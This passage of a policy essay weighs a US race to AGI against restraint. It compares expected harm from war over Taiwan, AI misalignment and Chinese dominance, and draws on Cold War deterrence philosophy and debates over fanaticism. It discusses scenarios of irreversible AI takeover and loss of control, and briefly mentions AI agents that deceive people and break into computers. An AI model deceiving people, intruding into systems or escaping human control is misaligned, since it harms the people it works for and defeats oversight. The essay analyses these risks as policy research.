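| Better policy | Racing, by 51 million | Restraint, by 2,850 million | Restraint, by 0.04 million |

The race advocate believes AGI would confer a decisive strategic advantage, which would give China a motive for preventive war, so he thinks racing adds three percentage points to the probability of war. But he expects alignment to be manageable and thinks racing adds little to the risk of extinction. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* suggests that racing might even reduce that risk, because a leading Chinese project would probably put less effort into preventing an AI takeover.

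The same essay could also undermine the advocate's verdict. It supports an American lead, but tentatively predicts that the average person's welfare under permanent Chinese rule would be fairly high. In its view, most of the loss would be moral progress that future generations missed. An advocate who agreed might put the loss to people now alive at 68 million rather than 680 million. Racing would then avert a harm of only 7 million and cause one of more than 16 million, so even the advocate should prefer restraint.

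Confidence that AI will do as it is told creates another problem for the advocate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI might increase the likelihood that people will misuse AI catastrophically, and Americans could misuse it too.

The pessimist's figures for extinction come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). In its example, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation based on independent assessments of each company's risk reduces that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The numbers are only illustrative, and the project says it is highly uncertain about them. It also describes extinction as only a possible result of takeover, so counting every takeover as 8.2 billion deaths may exaggerate the harm. But if only one takeover in ten killed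 everyone and the rest did no harm, racing would still add 287 million expected deaths compared with that regulation.

The pessimist estimates that the probability of Chinese dominance would fall by only three percentage points, because an AI that escaped human control would leave no government in power. Even if he thought Chinese dominance was as bad as extinction, that reduction would be worth only 246 million life-equivalents, less than a tenth of the harm from misalignment.

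The sceptic doubts that AI will be hard to control or militarily decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing an AI race would be much less frightening if the winner gained no decisive advantage, because the other countries together could resist it and might catch up. The sceptic still thinks racing adds two points to the probability of war, because Chinese leaders might act on a fear of American AI that he considers mistaken. If he thought they shared his doubts, he would have to lower that figure and might favour racing.

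### When war decides the matter

For the sceptic, the verdict depends on the war estimates. Racing averts a harm of 68,000 life-equivalents from Chinese dominance, so it is better only if it adds less than 1.3 percentage points to the probability of war. He should also favour racing if 2% of wars, instead of 5%, became a strategic nuclear exchange, because the harm added through war would then fall from 104,000 life-equivalents to 44,000.

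But this reasoning works only for someone who puts almost no weight on misalignment. If racing raises the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, it adds 82,000 expected deaths, enough to outweigh the dominance it averts even before counting any harm from war. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%. If racing increased that risk by a fifth and every such catastrophe killed everyone, it would add about 2 million expected deaths, roughly 20 times the harm it does through war.

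War could also decide the verdict if the two AI terms were large but nearly cancelled out. In the worked example, the misalignment and dominance terms are equal when dominance is as bad as 820 million deaths. Adding war raises the break-even value to 821 million, or 840 million in the famine case. War therefore changes the verdict only for someone whose estimate lies in that narrow range, and nobody can estimate so precisely how bad Chinese dominance would be.

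The risk of war matters more when the choice is between two ways of racing. Suppose the United States could develop AI at the same pace with or without a policy that adds two percentage points to the probability of war. The misalignment and dominance terms would then be the same either way, and avoiding the policy would prevent 104,000 expected deaths, or 2 million in the famine case. A government committed to racing therefore still has good reason to make its chip supply less dependent on Taiwan and to reassure China.

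### What to do when the probabilities are poorly known

When a probability is uncertain, expected harm depends only on its average. If there is a 90% chance that racing adds nothing to the risk of extinction and a 10% chance that it adds ten percentage points, the average increase is one point, which gives the same result as the worked example. So even an advocate who thinks racing probably won't affect misalignment has to include misalignment in the calculation.

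People who don't trust any single average can use ranges from the earlier estimates, with one point as the low figure for the cut in dominance.

| Term | Range of probabilities | Range of losses | Resulting range of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | −1 to +5 points | 5 to 100 million | −1 to +5 million |
| Misalignment | −2 to +3 points | 8.2 billion | −164 to +246 million |
| Chinese dominance averted | 1 to 10 points | 68 to 680 million | 0.7 to 68 million |

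Some values within the ranges favour racing and others favour restraint, so the ranges do not settle the verdict. Better estimates of the misalignment term would help most. That term could vary by 410 million, compared with 67 million for dominance and 6 million for war, and even its sign is uncertain.

One decision rule that needs no probabilities is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. But misaligned AGI could kill everyone under either policy, so this rule gives no reason to prefer either. Another rule, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed for the Cold War, is to choose the policy least likely to end in disaster, but that requires knowing at least which policy is more likely to do so.

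*Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best alternative. Applying this rule to the three sets of beliefs gives the following table, in millions of life-equivalents.

| Whose beliefs are correct | Regret from racing | Regret from restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Race advocate | 0 | 51 |
| Misalignment pessimist | 2,850 | 0 |
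| AI sceptic | 0.04 | 0 |
| Maximum regret | 2,850 | 51 |

Restraint loses 51 million lives if the advocate is right, while racing loses 2,850 million if the pessimist is right, so the rule favors restraint. Comparing expected harm also favors restraint here, unless the pessimist is very unlikely to be right. Even with a 98% chance that the advocate is right and a 2% chance that the pessimist is, the expected loss is about 50 million lives from restraint and 57 million from racing.

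An advocate could fairly object that extreme beliefs determine the result. If he added a fourth row in which Chinese laboratories are so careless that racing reduces the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, restraint would have a maximum regret of about 3.3 billion. Racing would then minimize maximum regret, even if almost nobody thought the new row was likely. Minimax regret helps identify the worst mistakes, but it provides no way to decide which beliefs belong in the table.

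### The value of learning one estimate better

Research on an uncertain estimate is useful only if the answer could change the decision. Suppose a government estimates that Chinese dominance would be as bad as 500 million deaths, so a race that cuts its probability by ten percentage points would prevent the equivalent of 50 million deaths. The government also thinks racing is equally likely to add zero or two percentage points to the risk of extinction. The average is one point, or 82 million expected deaths, so without further evidence the government should not race.

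If it learned before choosing that the true figure was zero, it would race and gain about 50 million life-equivalents compared with restraint. If it learned that the figure was two points, it would still hold back, so knowing the figure would gain it nothing. Each answer has a 50% chance, so learning the figure is worth about 25 million life-equivalents.

Learning how bad dominance would be is worth less. If the loss were equally likely to be 100 million or 900 million, the government would race only if it learned the loss was 900 million. It would then gain about 8 million, and since the chance of that is one in two, the information would be worth about 4 million. Learning whether racing adds zero or four percentage points to the probability of war would be worth nothing, because the government would hold back either way.

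Better evidence can also reduce what customers lose under a cautious policy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that promises to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI progress. The regulator does not know how much protection a month of safety research provides, so the promises have to hold for every amount it can't rule out. In one example, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years under a policy that works even if the research provides little protection. If the regulator knew the research provided more protection, the smallest loss under a policy of the same kind would be 4.1%.

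*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes a way to get such evidence. An outside agency would build AI forecasters that could read every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. They would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months, and regulators would act if the probabilities rose too high. To help with the choice between racing and restraint, the forecasters would also need to estimate the risk if AI development were slower.

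A government can also decide in advance what evidence would make it slow down. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, proposed setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If a laboratory crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as developing new applications. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also favours preparing now, despite substantial uncertainty about whether a slowdown will be necessary. A government that prepares in this way loses little if the danger proves small. But a threshold helps only if laboratories detect the danger in time, and the evidence may arrive too late if the government keeps racing while it waits.

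### The objection that these sums give false precision

Many people distrust such calculations because the inputs are guesses. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and lists 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to start one. It doesn't estimate any probabilities, because that would take considerable guesswork and the results would probably be quite mistaken. Experts disagree even about whether any incident since 1945 came close to nuclear war. Estimating how much an AI race would add to the risk is harder still, since there has never been a race to AGI.

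Exact results can also make guesses look like measurements. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that in one example the United States and China could sustain an agreement to pause AI development through month 18.9. The calculation values a country's survival at 1 and its control of AI at 4, and Gan says no evidence guides these numbers. The agreement could last through month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if it cost twice as much.

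Defenders of such estimates usually reply that people who refuse to calculate still rely on guesses. Someone who says that the United States must race because Chinese dominance would be intolerable has implicitly judged that racing adds too little extinction risk to matter. Writing down a number lets others challenge that judgement. Baum and his co-authors themselves think policy needs better probabilities. For example, keeping nuclear forces on high alert may deter an attack but makes an accidental launch more likely, so the right level of alert depends on which danger is greater.

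Break-even values also require less precision than a forecast. In the worked example, a reader only has to judge whether Chinese dominance would be worse than about a tenth of humanity dying. The figure of 821 million suggests more accuracy than the inputs can support. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly recommends that readers not fixate on the specific numbers.

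Some of the conclusions would hold even if the estimates were far off. In the worked example, the harm from war would have to be almost 800 times greater to match the harm from misalignment. The race advocate's verdict is much less secure, because it would reverse if racing added 0.9 percentage points to the risk of extinction instead of 0.2, and nobody can measure a difference that small.

A calculation can also mislead because of how it is set up. In Gan's model of agreements, a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish its AI can also end the danger from the other country's AI, and a 79% chance if it can't. Varying the probabilities in only one version of the model would not reveal that difference.

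## The Cold War debate over nuclear war and Soviet domination

During the Cold War, philosophers argued over a choice much like the one between racing to AGI and restraint. The United States could keep its nuclear weapons and accept some risk of nuclear war, or give them up and accept a higher risk of Soviet domination. People who thought domination was worse than nuclear war said "better dead than Red", and their opponents said "better Red than dead".

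### Russell and Hook

The best-known exchange was between the British philosopher Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook. The New Leader, an American magazine, published Hook's "Foreign Policy for Survival" on 7 April 1958. A record in the Russell Archives shows that the magazine wrote to Russell about it three days later. In July it continued the exchange with Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

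Russell held that if the Soviet Union would not agree to disarm, the West should disarm alone, even if this led to Communist rule, because tyranny, unlike human extinction, would one day end. Hook thought the West would lose its freedom if it refused to risk war, and that readiness to fight was the best way to avoid both Communist rule and extinction. In 1962 The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* described Russell's public image as that of "better red than dead" Bertie.

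In October 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Russell wrote that he would prefer all the chaos of an atomic war to a tyranny's domination of the whole world. Hook later reminded readers that Russell had wanted the United States to use its monopoly to impose its will on the Soviet Union. Russell's change of mind was not necessarily inconsistent, because by 1958 both sides had hydrogen bombs and a war would have been far more destructive. Amodei changed his mind about the pace of AI in much the same way, while still fearing domination.

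Russell claimed that tyrannies end, and Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed within his readers' lifetimes. His claim is harder to apply to the kind of dictatorship Aschenbrenner fears, which would have obedient robots.

In Partisan Review, Hook (1962) called the idea that the West must choose between nuclear war and surrender "patently absurd". He argued that the balance of terror could continue until both sides disarmed under inspection. He insisted on inspection because the Soviet Union had prepared nuclear tests while claiming to observe a moratorium. Another contributor to the same issue, in *The Cold War and the West* (1962), rejected the slogans for both war and surrender while other courses remained open. The equivalent courses today are conditional restraint or a verified agreement, and Hook's worry about cheating applies to both.

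Hook also warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead". Giving way to a rival does not guarantee survival, and much the same is true of AI. If the United States held back and China built a misaligned AGI, Americans could lose the race and then be killed by that AGI.

### From a slogan to a trade of probabilities

No policy offered a straight choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war, so McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, asked how much extra risk of domination people should accept for a given reduction in the risk of war. His rule was that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, provided that the increase in probability is not much larger than the decrease and the policy has no other serious drawbacks. The worse the first outcome is compared with the second, the larger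 the acceptable increase.

McMahan thought nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination even for Americans. Most people under Soviet rule found life worth living, and most Americans probably would too. Anyone who would rather die than submit could still refuse and die, but people who would rather live would have no choice in a nuclear war. A war also wouldn't preserve the freedom it was fought for, since any government that emerged afterward would probably be authoritarian. The same reasoning applies to a choice between Chinese dominance and extinction. It makes it hard to argue that Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad for people now alive as the 8.2 billion deaths in the worst AI catastrophe.

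McMahan also saw a weakness in his own case. If the risk of nuclear war under deterrence were already very low, disarmament could reduce it only slightly, while the risk of domination could rise much more. The same limit applies to the case for restraint in AI. Someone who puts the total risk from misalignment at 0.12% cannot claim that restraint would lower it by a whole percentage point.

### Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle

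Gregory Kavka defended nuclear deterrence in "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice" (1980). A superpower that practises deterrence risks nuclear war, while one that renounces it runs a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. Kavka asked which option a utilitarian should choose, counting the interests of all humanity.

Kavka thought people lacked the numbers needed to calculate expected harm. Seager (1984) explains in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?* that Kavka assumed people know roughly how the probabilities compare but do not reliably know their values. Kavka also rejected maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin would recommend disarming even if the chance of war were one in a billion, because nuclear war, the worst outcome of deterrence, is worse than domination, the worst outcome of disarmament.

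His alternative, the Disaster Avoidance Principle, is to choose the option least likely to end in any disaster. He meant it for cases where nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities or the losses, but people can confidently say which option is more likely to end in disaster. The disasters must all be extremely bad and roughly comparable in size. The rule also makes little sense if the probabilities are nearly equal, since a tiny reduction in overall risk would then justify risking the graver disaster. Kavka concluded that deterrence was permissible.

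Kavka's principle depends heavily on its condition about the size of the disasters. Suppose deterrence has a 5% chance of ending in war and disarmament a 30% chance of ending in domination. The principle favours deterrence. A comparison of expected harm does too, unless war is more than six times as bad as domination. War could easily be that much worse if it might kill everyone, and following the principle would then mean accepting more expected harm for a lower chance of disaster.

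Applying the principle to AI means adding up how much racing changes the chance of each disaster. The first row below compares racing with unilateral restraint, using the invented figures from the discussion of China's response. The second row uses the worked example from the previous section. Both rows assume that no two disasters happen together.

| Source of the figures | War | Misalignment catastrophe | Chinese dominance | Any disaster |
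|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's response | +2.1 points | +2.3 points | −1.5 points | +2.9 points |
| Worked example | +2 points | +1 point | −10 points | −7 points |

The principle favours restraint under the first set of figures and racing under the second. Kavka could take it for granted that disarmament was more likely than deterrence to end in disaster, but nobody can be as sure which AI policy is more likely to do so.

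The disasters are not comparable in size either. In the worked example, misaligned AGI is about 1,600 times as bad as a war, and Chinese dominance lies in between. Under a rule that counts each as one disaster, adding one percentage point of extinction risk would be justified if it removed two points of war risk. To rely on Kavka, an advocate of racing would first have to show that Chinese dominance is nearly as bad as extinction, perhaps by arguing that it would be permanent.

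### Lackey's comparison of deaths

Douglas Lackey used utilitarian reasoning to reach the opposite verdict in "Missiles and Morals" (1982) and restated the argument in *Immoral Risks* (1985). He compared the most likely nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides fire, with the most likely one after unilateral American disarmament, in which only the Soviet Union fires. He estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. If lives are what matters, deterrence is better only if it makes a two-sided war more than fifteen times less likely than a one-sided attack would be after disarmament. Lackey did not believe deterrence reduced the risk that much.

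Suppose a one-sided attack would kill 10 million people and a two-sided war 150 million. If deterrence has a 2% chance of ending in war, it causes 3 million expected deaths. Disarmament would cause as many only if it led to a 30% chance of a Soviet attack. If the chance were 10%, it would cause 1 million.

This sum leaves out the possibility of Soviet domination without an attack. If disarmament also had a 25% chance of ending in a bloodless Soviet takeover, and people judged a takeover to be as bad as 20 million deaths, that risk would add the equivalent of 5 million deaths to the expected harm of disarmament, making deterrence the better choice. Lackey knew that many people worried about nuclear blackmail and dealt with it separately, but he treated lives saved and lost as the primary effects. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka describes deterrence as protection against both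 nuclear attack and "nuclear blackmail leading to world domination". Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely and how bad blackmail would be, which can't be determined from a ratio of deaths.

Kavka and Russell Hardin both criticized Lackey in 1983. Kavka raised doubts about unilateral disarmament, while Hardin compared it with disarmament by both sides. Hardin's comparison matters because a policy can be better than deterrence but worse than a third option. McMahan conceded this about his own argument, noting that an arsenal just large enough to deter a nuclear attack might be better than either the policy of the time or disarmament.

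Lackey's method applies to AI better than his conclusion does. His figure of fifteen is a break-even value like those in the previous section. The equivalent for AI is how many times worse extinction would be than Chinese dominance, which is 12 to 120 on the earlier estimates. But a critic who counted only deaths, as Lackey did, would give a bloodless Chinese victory no weight, which would settle the comparison before any calculation.

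Lackey also asked how long deterrence could last. He supposed that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, and that American drivers kill 20,000 people a year. Deterrence would then have to last 10,000 years without catastrophe to be no deadlier than driving, and he doubted that anyone could honestly expect that. Rendall (2022), who co-wrote the triple-risk paper, similarly argues that nuclear war is unlikely in the short run but inevitable if deterrence continues indefinitely. At 1% a year, the chance of war is 26% over 30 years and 63% over a century, so Kavka's "smaller risk" may not stay smaller.

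This objection has less force against an AGI race, which its advocates expect to be over within years, than against what comes afterwards. If both countries end up with superintelligence and neither trusts the other, they may have to avoid disaster year after year, as nuclear powers do now.

### Where the analogy fails

In the Cold War debate, a policy that made Soviet domination less likely made nuclear war more likely. Racing to build AGI probably makes two disasters more likely, war and misaligned AGI, in return for making domination less likely. Since neither the United States nor China gains if an AI escapes control, they also have more reason to cooperate on that danger than the superpowers had on most of the dangers they faced.

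For anyone who takes extinction seriously, a war over Taiwan adds so little to expected harm that the choice is again between two disasters. The Cold War arguments then fit best with loss of control, rather than a war over Taiwan, in place of nuclear war.

Racing is also meant to work differently from deterrence. Kavka pointed out that a deterrent threat succeeds when nobody has to carry it out, and used this to argue that it can be right to intend a retaliation that it would be wrong to perform. But a country can win a race to AGI only by building it, so success itself brings the risk of misalignment.

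In the 1980s nobody doubted what nuclear weapons could do to a country that had none, but no one has shown that AGI would give a decisive strategic advantage. The United States would also keep its thousands of nuclear warheads if it held back on AGI, so it would concede much less than under the disarmament Russell and Lackey defended, and should face a lower risk of domination. Advocates of racing can reply that AI might make those warheads useless, but they have to argue for that step, which Kavka did not need.

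The Cold War competition over new weapons is a closer parallel to an AGI race. McMahan described how each superpower felt obliged to continue its research in case the other made a discovery that brought "a decisive strategic advantage". American and Soviet work on missile defence left both sides less secure. It led to missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which made each side fear a first strike as missiles became more accurate. Critics of racing expect AGI to follow this pattern, although one example cannot show that it will.

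The war that people now fear would also begin over a third party's territory, which has some precedent in the Cold War. Lackey reported that the British and French feared a superpower war fought over their countries. He calculated that the five states practising deterrence had only 33% of the world's population, so the other two-thirds bore the risk without taking part. He drew on the legal scholar George Fletcher's view that imposing a risk is fair only if the people exposed to it can impose a similar one in return, as drivers do on each other.

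Taiwan's 23 million people clearly fall under Fletcher's principle, because they cannot expose Americans or Chinese to a comparable danger and neither country's government needs their consent to race to AGI. But they would also be among the first to suffer from Chinese dominance, so some might want the United States to race. The principle therefore supports giving Taiwan a say and better protection more clearly than it supports restraint. An American president could also stay out of a war over Taiwan, but would not have had that choice in a Soviet nuclear attack.

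### The slogan in the AI debate

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite the slogan "better dead than Red" as a warning. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they say it implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that similar reasoning could lead officials in an AI race to tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. If several powers took the same gamble, the result would be what they call "global Russian roulette".

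They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton's threshold for an acceptable risk was about three in a million. A 10% risk of losing control is more than 30,000 times as high. The Manhattan Project was also in a race, against Nazi Germany, so people can fear a terrible enemy without accepting such odds.

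An official could defend a double-digit risk of extinction only with very strong beliefs about the alternative. Suppose racing added ten percentage points to the risk of extinction and cut the chance of Chinese dominance by as much as fifty points. Racing would be the better policy only if dominance were more than a fifth as bad as extinction, or worse than about 1.6 billion deaths.

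## Deaths soon against harms to the far future

People who oppose racing sometimes contrast the concrete deaths of a war over Taiwan with the speculative harms of AGI. Calling a harm concrete can mean that it would come soon, that it is fairly likely, or that good evidence supports the estimate. A harm can have any of these features without the others, and it is not obvious that any of them should give the harm more weight.

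| Harm | When it would fall | How much racing changes its probability | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional war over Taiwan | Within months of the first attack | −1 to +5 points by 2030 | Past wars, war games, forecasts of invasion |
| Strategic nuclear exchange | Within days, with famine for years | 2% to 5% of the change for war | War games |
| Catastrophe from misaligned AGI | Perhaps within a decade or two | −2 to +3 points | Incidents with weaker systems, expert opinion |
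| Permanent Chinese dictatorship | Over many generations | −0.8 points in the middle view | Past dictatorships, guesses about AGI |

A nuclear exchange would come soon, but racing changes its probability very little. A misaligned AGI might kill people only a few years after a war would, although the evidence about it is much weaker. A permanent dictatorship would mostly harm people who are not yet born.

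### Whether later harms count for less

Economists usually give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones, for reasons such as that money can earn interest and people in the future may be richer. Pure discounting goes further and counts a harm for less merely because it comes later.

The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued against pure discounting in a 1992 essay. They asked readers to imagine learning, at 21, that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a pure discount rate of 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would count as much as about 700 million deaths today.

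Parfit thought that people who discount the future often use time as a stand-in for something else, such as uncertainty, which they should consider directly. If a dictatorship did the same harm every year forever, discounting at 1% a year would make its total harm equal to about 100 years' worth. Without discounting, a 1% chance each year that the dictatorship would fall gives the same result, because its expected length would be 100 years. But that chance is an estimate about dictatorships that evidence can change. If robot soldiers cut it to 0.1% a year, the expected length would rise to 1,000 years.

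Another defence of discounting appeals to personal ties. People may care more about their children than about strangers, and their ties to later generations grow steadily weaker. Parfit objected that weak ties give no reason to discount grave harms, and that the discount rate would have to fall over time, presumably because someone's ties to people 1,000 years away are hardly stronger than their ties to people 1,001 years away. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, finds neither objection convincing. He thinks moral philosophers, who broadly agree on a rate of zero, may have neglected reasons based on personal ties.

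Even someone who accepts pure discounting cannot use it to dismiss misalignment. At 1% a year, a death from misalignment in 2036 counts for about 7% less than a death from war in 2029. Discounting makes a large difference only over generations, so it mainly affects the weight given to permanent dictatorship and to the future that extinction would prevent.

### People who may never exist

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. One of the main disputes in population ethics is whether their absence would be a loss. Many people think we ought to avoid creating bad lives but aren't required to create good ones, a view Thomas (2019) calls the Asymmetry in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*. On this view, extinction is terrible mainly because of the people it kills, which is how the break-even calculations counted it.

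Ignoring people who may never exist can favour developing AGI sooner. Bostrom counts only existing people when he calculates the deaths that earlier AGI might prevent, and he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours moving even sooner. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls such accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Replying to criticism of his own paper, Bostrom has said that he would not endorse its narrow stance all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible view.

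Counting future people does not necessarily favour restraint either. Extinction and a permanent dictatorship would both affect them, so the answer depends on how much of the future's value a dictatorship would destroy. The table below uses the worked example, in which racing raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point and cuts the chance of Chinese dominance by ten. It assumes a 50% chance that dominance would be permanent and that 10^16 people could live in the future.

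| What counts | Harm added through misalignment | Harm averted by reducing dominance | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 82 million | 68 million at most | Restraint |
| Everyone, if permanent dictatorship destroys 10% of the future's value | 100 trillion | 50 trillion | Restraint |
| Everyone, if it destroys 30% | 100 trillion | 150 trillion | Racing |
| People now alive and bad future lives, if it makes one life in 1,000 bad | 82 million | 500 billion | Racing |

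The last row, which treats a bad life as equal to a death, is the closest to the Asymmetry. It gives the strongest case for racing, even though it ignores all the good lives that extinction would prevent. But anyone who uses it to argue for racing would need to show that a future without Chinese dominance would contain less misery. An American dictatorship or a misaligned AI could also create bad lives, and racing might make both more likely.

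### Tiny chances of enormous harm

The figure of 10^16 future lives comes from Bostrom, who considers it conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes Bostrom's inference that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Cutting it by one in a billion would then be worth 10 million lives.

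That is almost twice the 5.2 million expected deaths from a US–China war in the worked example. A government that accepted the figure could justify starting such a war if doing so cut the risk of extinction by slightly more than one in two billion, provided the war did not itself add to that risk. It could never measure so small an effect, so almost any theory about AI could be used to argue for war.

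Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. A fanatical theory ranks even the tiniest chance of a good enough outcome above the certainty of a modest one. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives the example of a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria or fund research with a minute chance of enabling infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

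Wilkinson accepts this conclusion. He replies to those who find it absurd that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. For instance, jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has stranger consequences than accepting it.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to avoid preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a near-certain smaller one. Suppose you will die tonight, but God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he then offers 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and barely reduces the chance of getting them, so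 each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, your chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10^21.

Anyone who wants to avoid this ending must either refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it accepts the whole series and *timid* if it sometimes refuses a slightly smaller chance of a larger prize, however large that prize is. Stopping early seems sensible because, as Kosonen points out in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, you could have had ten billion years with a probability of over 99%. But a defender of a timid theory has to explain why a 0.1% fall in probability was acceptable at one step but not at a later one, when the gain was again tenfold.

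One explanation is that the value of extra happy lives levels off as their number grows. The value of saving future generations would then depend on how many people had already lived well. Wilkinson objects that a decision today could depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect.

Fanatics face problems too. Kosonen describes a gamble with no upper limit on its prize. A fanatic values this gamble more than any prize she could win from it, so whatever she won, she would pay $100 to exchange it for another play. If she foresaw this, she would pay $50 beforehand to stop herself from making the exchange, although she could have kept her winnings for free by refusing every offer. Kosonen concludes that the debate over fanaticism remains unresolved.

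*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The difficulty is deciding what to treat as a single possibility. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel 2023) notes that a gamble can consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore. If the chance of a US–China war is 2% a year, the chance that it starts in any particular minute is about 1 in 26 million, and a government that treated each of those chances as zero would ignore the risk of war altogether.

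*Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends Monton by arguing that people should judge repeated choices together. A seat belt makes little difference on a one-mile drive, but the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. Similarly, one more export control might add one in a million to the chance of war, while ten years of similar measures could add a percentage point. Officials who judged each measure separately could dismiss the danger every time.

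Once someone adds up the measures this way, the choice between racing and restraint does not depend on tiny chances. One percentage point of extinction risk is 1 in 100, far above any reasonable threshold for ignoring a risk. The charge of fanaticism does apply to someone who thinks racing changes that risk by one in a billion and relies on 10^16 future lives to make the change important.

A nuclear war could also have permanent effects. In the worked example, if 1% of strategic exchanges led to permanent collapse, as assumed earlier, racing would add 1 in 100,000 to the chance of collapse. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives about the same figure for the reduction in risk from spending $1 billion on AI safety, and treats it as too large to ignore.

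If 10^16 future lives are at stake, the extinction risk added by the war would count as 100 billion lives, compared with 104,000 expected deaths in the war itself. Critics who dismiss the far future as speculative therefore leave out what might be the largest part of their own case against war. Including it still would not make the war decisive for most people, because one added percentage point of extinction risk would count 1,000 times as much.

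### Poor evidence

Many people prefer a known risk to an unknown one. Daniel Ellsberg showed this in 1961 with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The first urn holds 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the second. When people are offered a prize for drawing a particular colour, many choose the first urn whether the colour is red or black. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. It is hard to justify as a judgement of probability, since red and black cannot both have less than a 50% chance in the second urn, but it might be reasonable as a kind of caution.

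Racing and restraint both carry unknown risks, so caution does not obviously favour either. Suppose the evidence supports only these ranges, which are invented:

| | Risk of extinction | Chance of Chinese dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 2% to 12% | 1% to 8% |
| Restraint | 1% to 10% | 3% to 18% |

Someone very averse to ambiguity would use the highest figure in each range. If Chinese dominance is as bad as 680 million deaths, the expected harm is 1,038 million life-equivalents under racing and 942 million under restraint, so restraint is better. But if careless Chinese laboratories might raise the extinction risk under restraint to 12% as well, the expected harm of restraint would rise to 1,106 million and racing would be better.

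Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, considers the deeper problem that any action has countless effects nobody can foresee. Helping an old lady across the road may change which children people conceive, and one of those children might become a murderous dictator. Greaves thinks this ignorance is harmless, because refusing to help is just as likely to produce a dictator, so the foreseeable benefit of helping can decide the matter.

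She calls the harder cases "complex cluelessness". In these, we have reasons to expect an action's long-term effects to be much better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is giving bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments that this is good and others that it is bad.

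Racing fits this description well. It might prevent a permanent Chinese dictatorship, cause a permanent American one, or end human control altogether, and these possibilities are not symmetrical. Greaves explores the idea that in such cases people should hold a set of probability estimates instead of choosing one. A person might keep both the race advocate's and the misalignment pessimist's estimates from the earlier comparison, which lead to opposite policies. Either policy would then be permissible under the most lenient rule she considers, while neither would be under the strictest.

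Besides saving lives, preventing a war has large effects that are hard to foresee, including on when AGI arrives and how safe it is. The bednet example shows that a definite immediate benefit does not remove this kind of uncertainty, so we cannot avoid it by setting aside the far future and counting only the deaths in a war. However, Greaves does not rule out the simpler reply that people should act on their best estimate.

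### One standard for every harm

Misalignment is about as speculative as Chinese lock-in. Nobody has built AGI, let alone lost control of it or used it to rule the world. Researchers have seen AI agents deceive people and break into computers, and historians have studied many dictatorships, but both kinds of evidence are far removed from the outcomes people fear.

Even the number of war deaths an AI race would add is harder to estimate than it seems. War games give a fair idea of how many people might die if China invaded Taiwan, but they don't show whether an AI race would lead China to invade. That depends on what Chinese leaders come to believe about a technology that does not yet exist.

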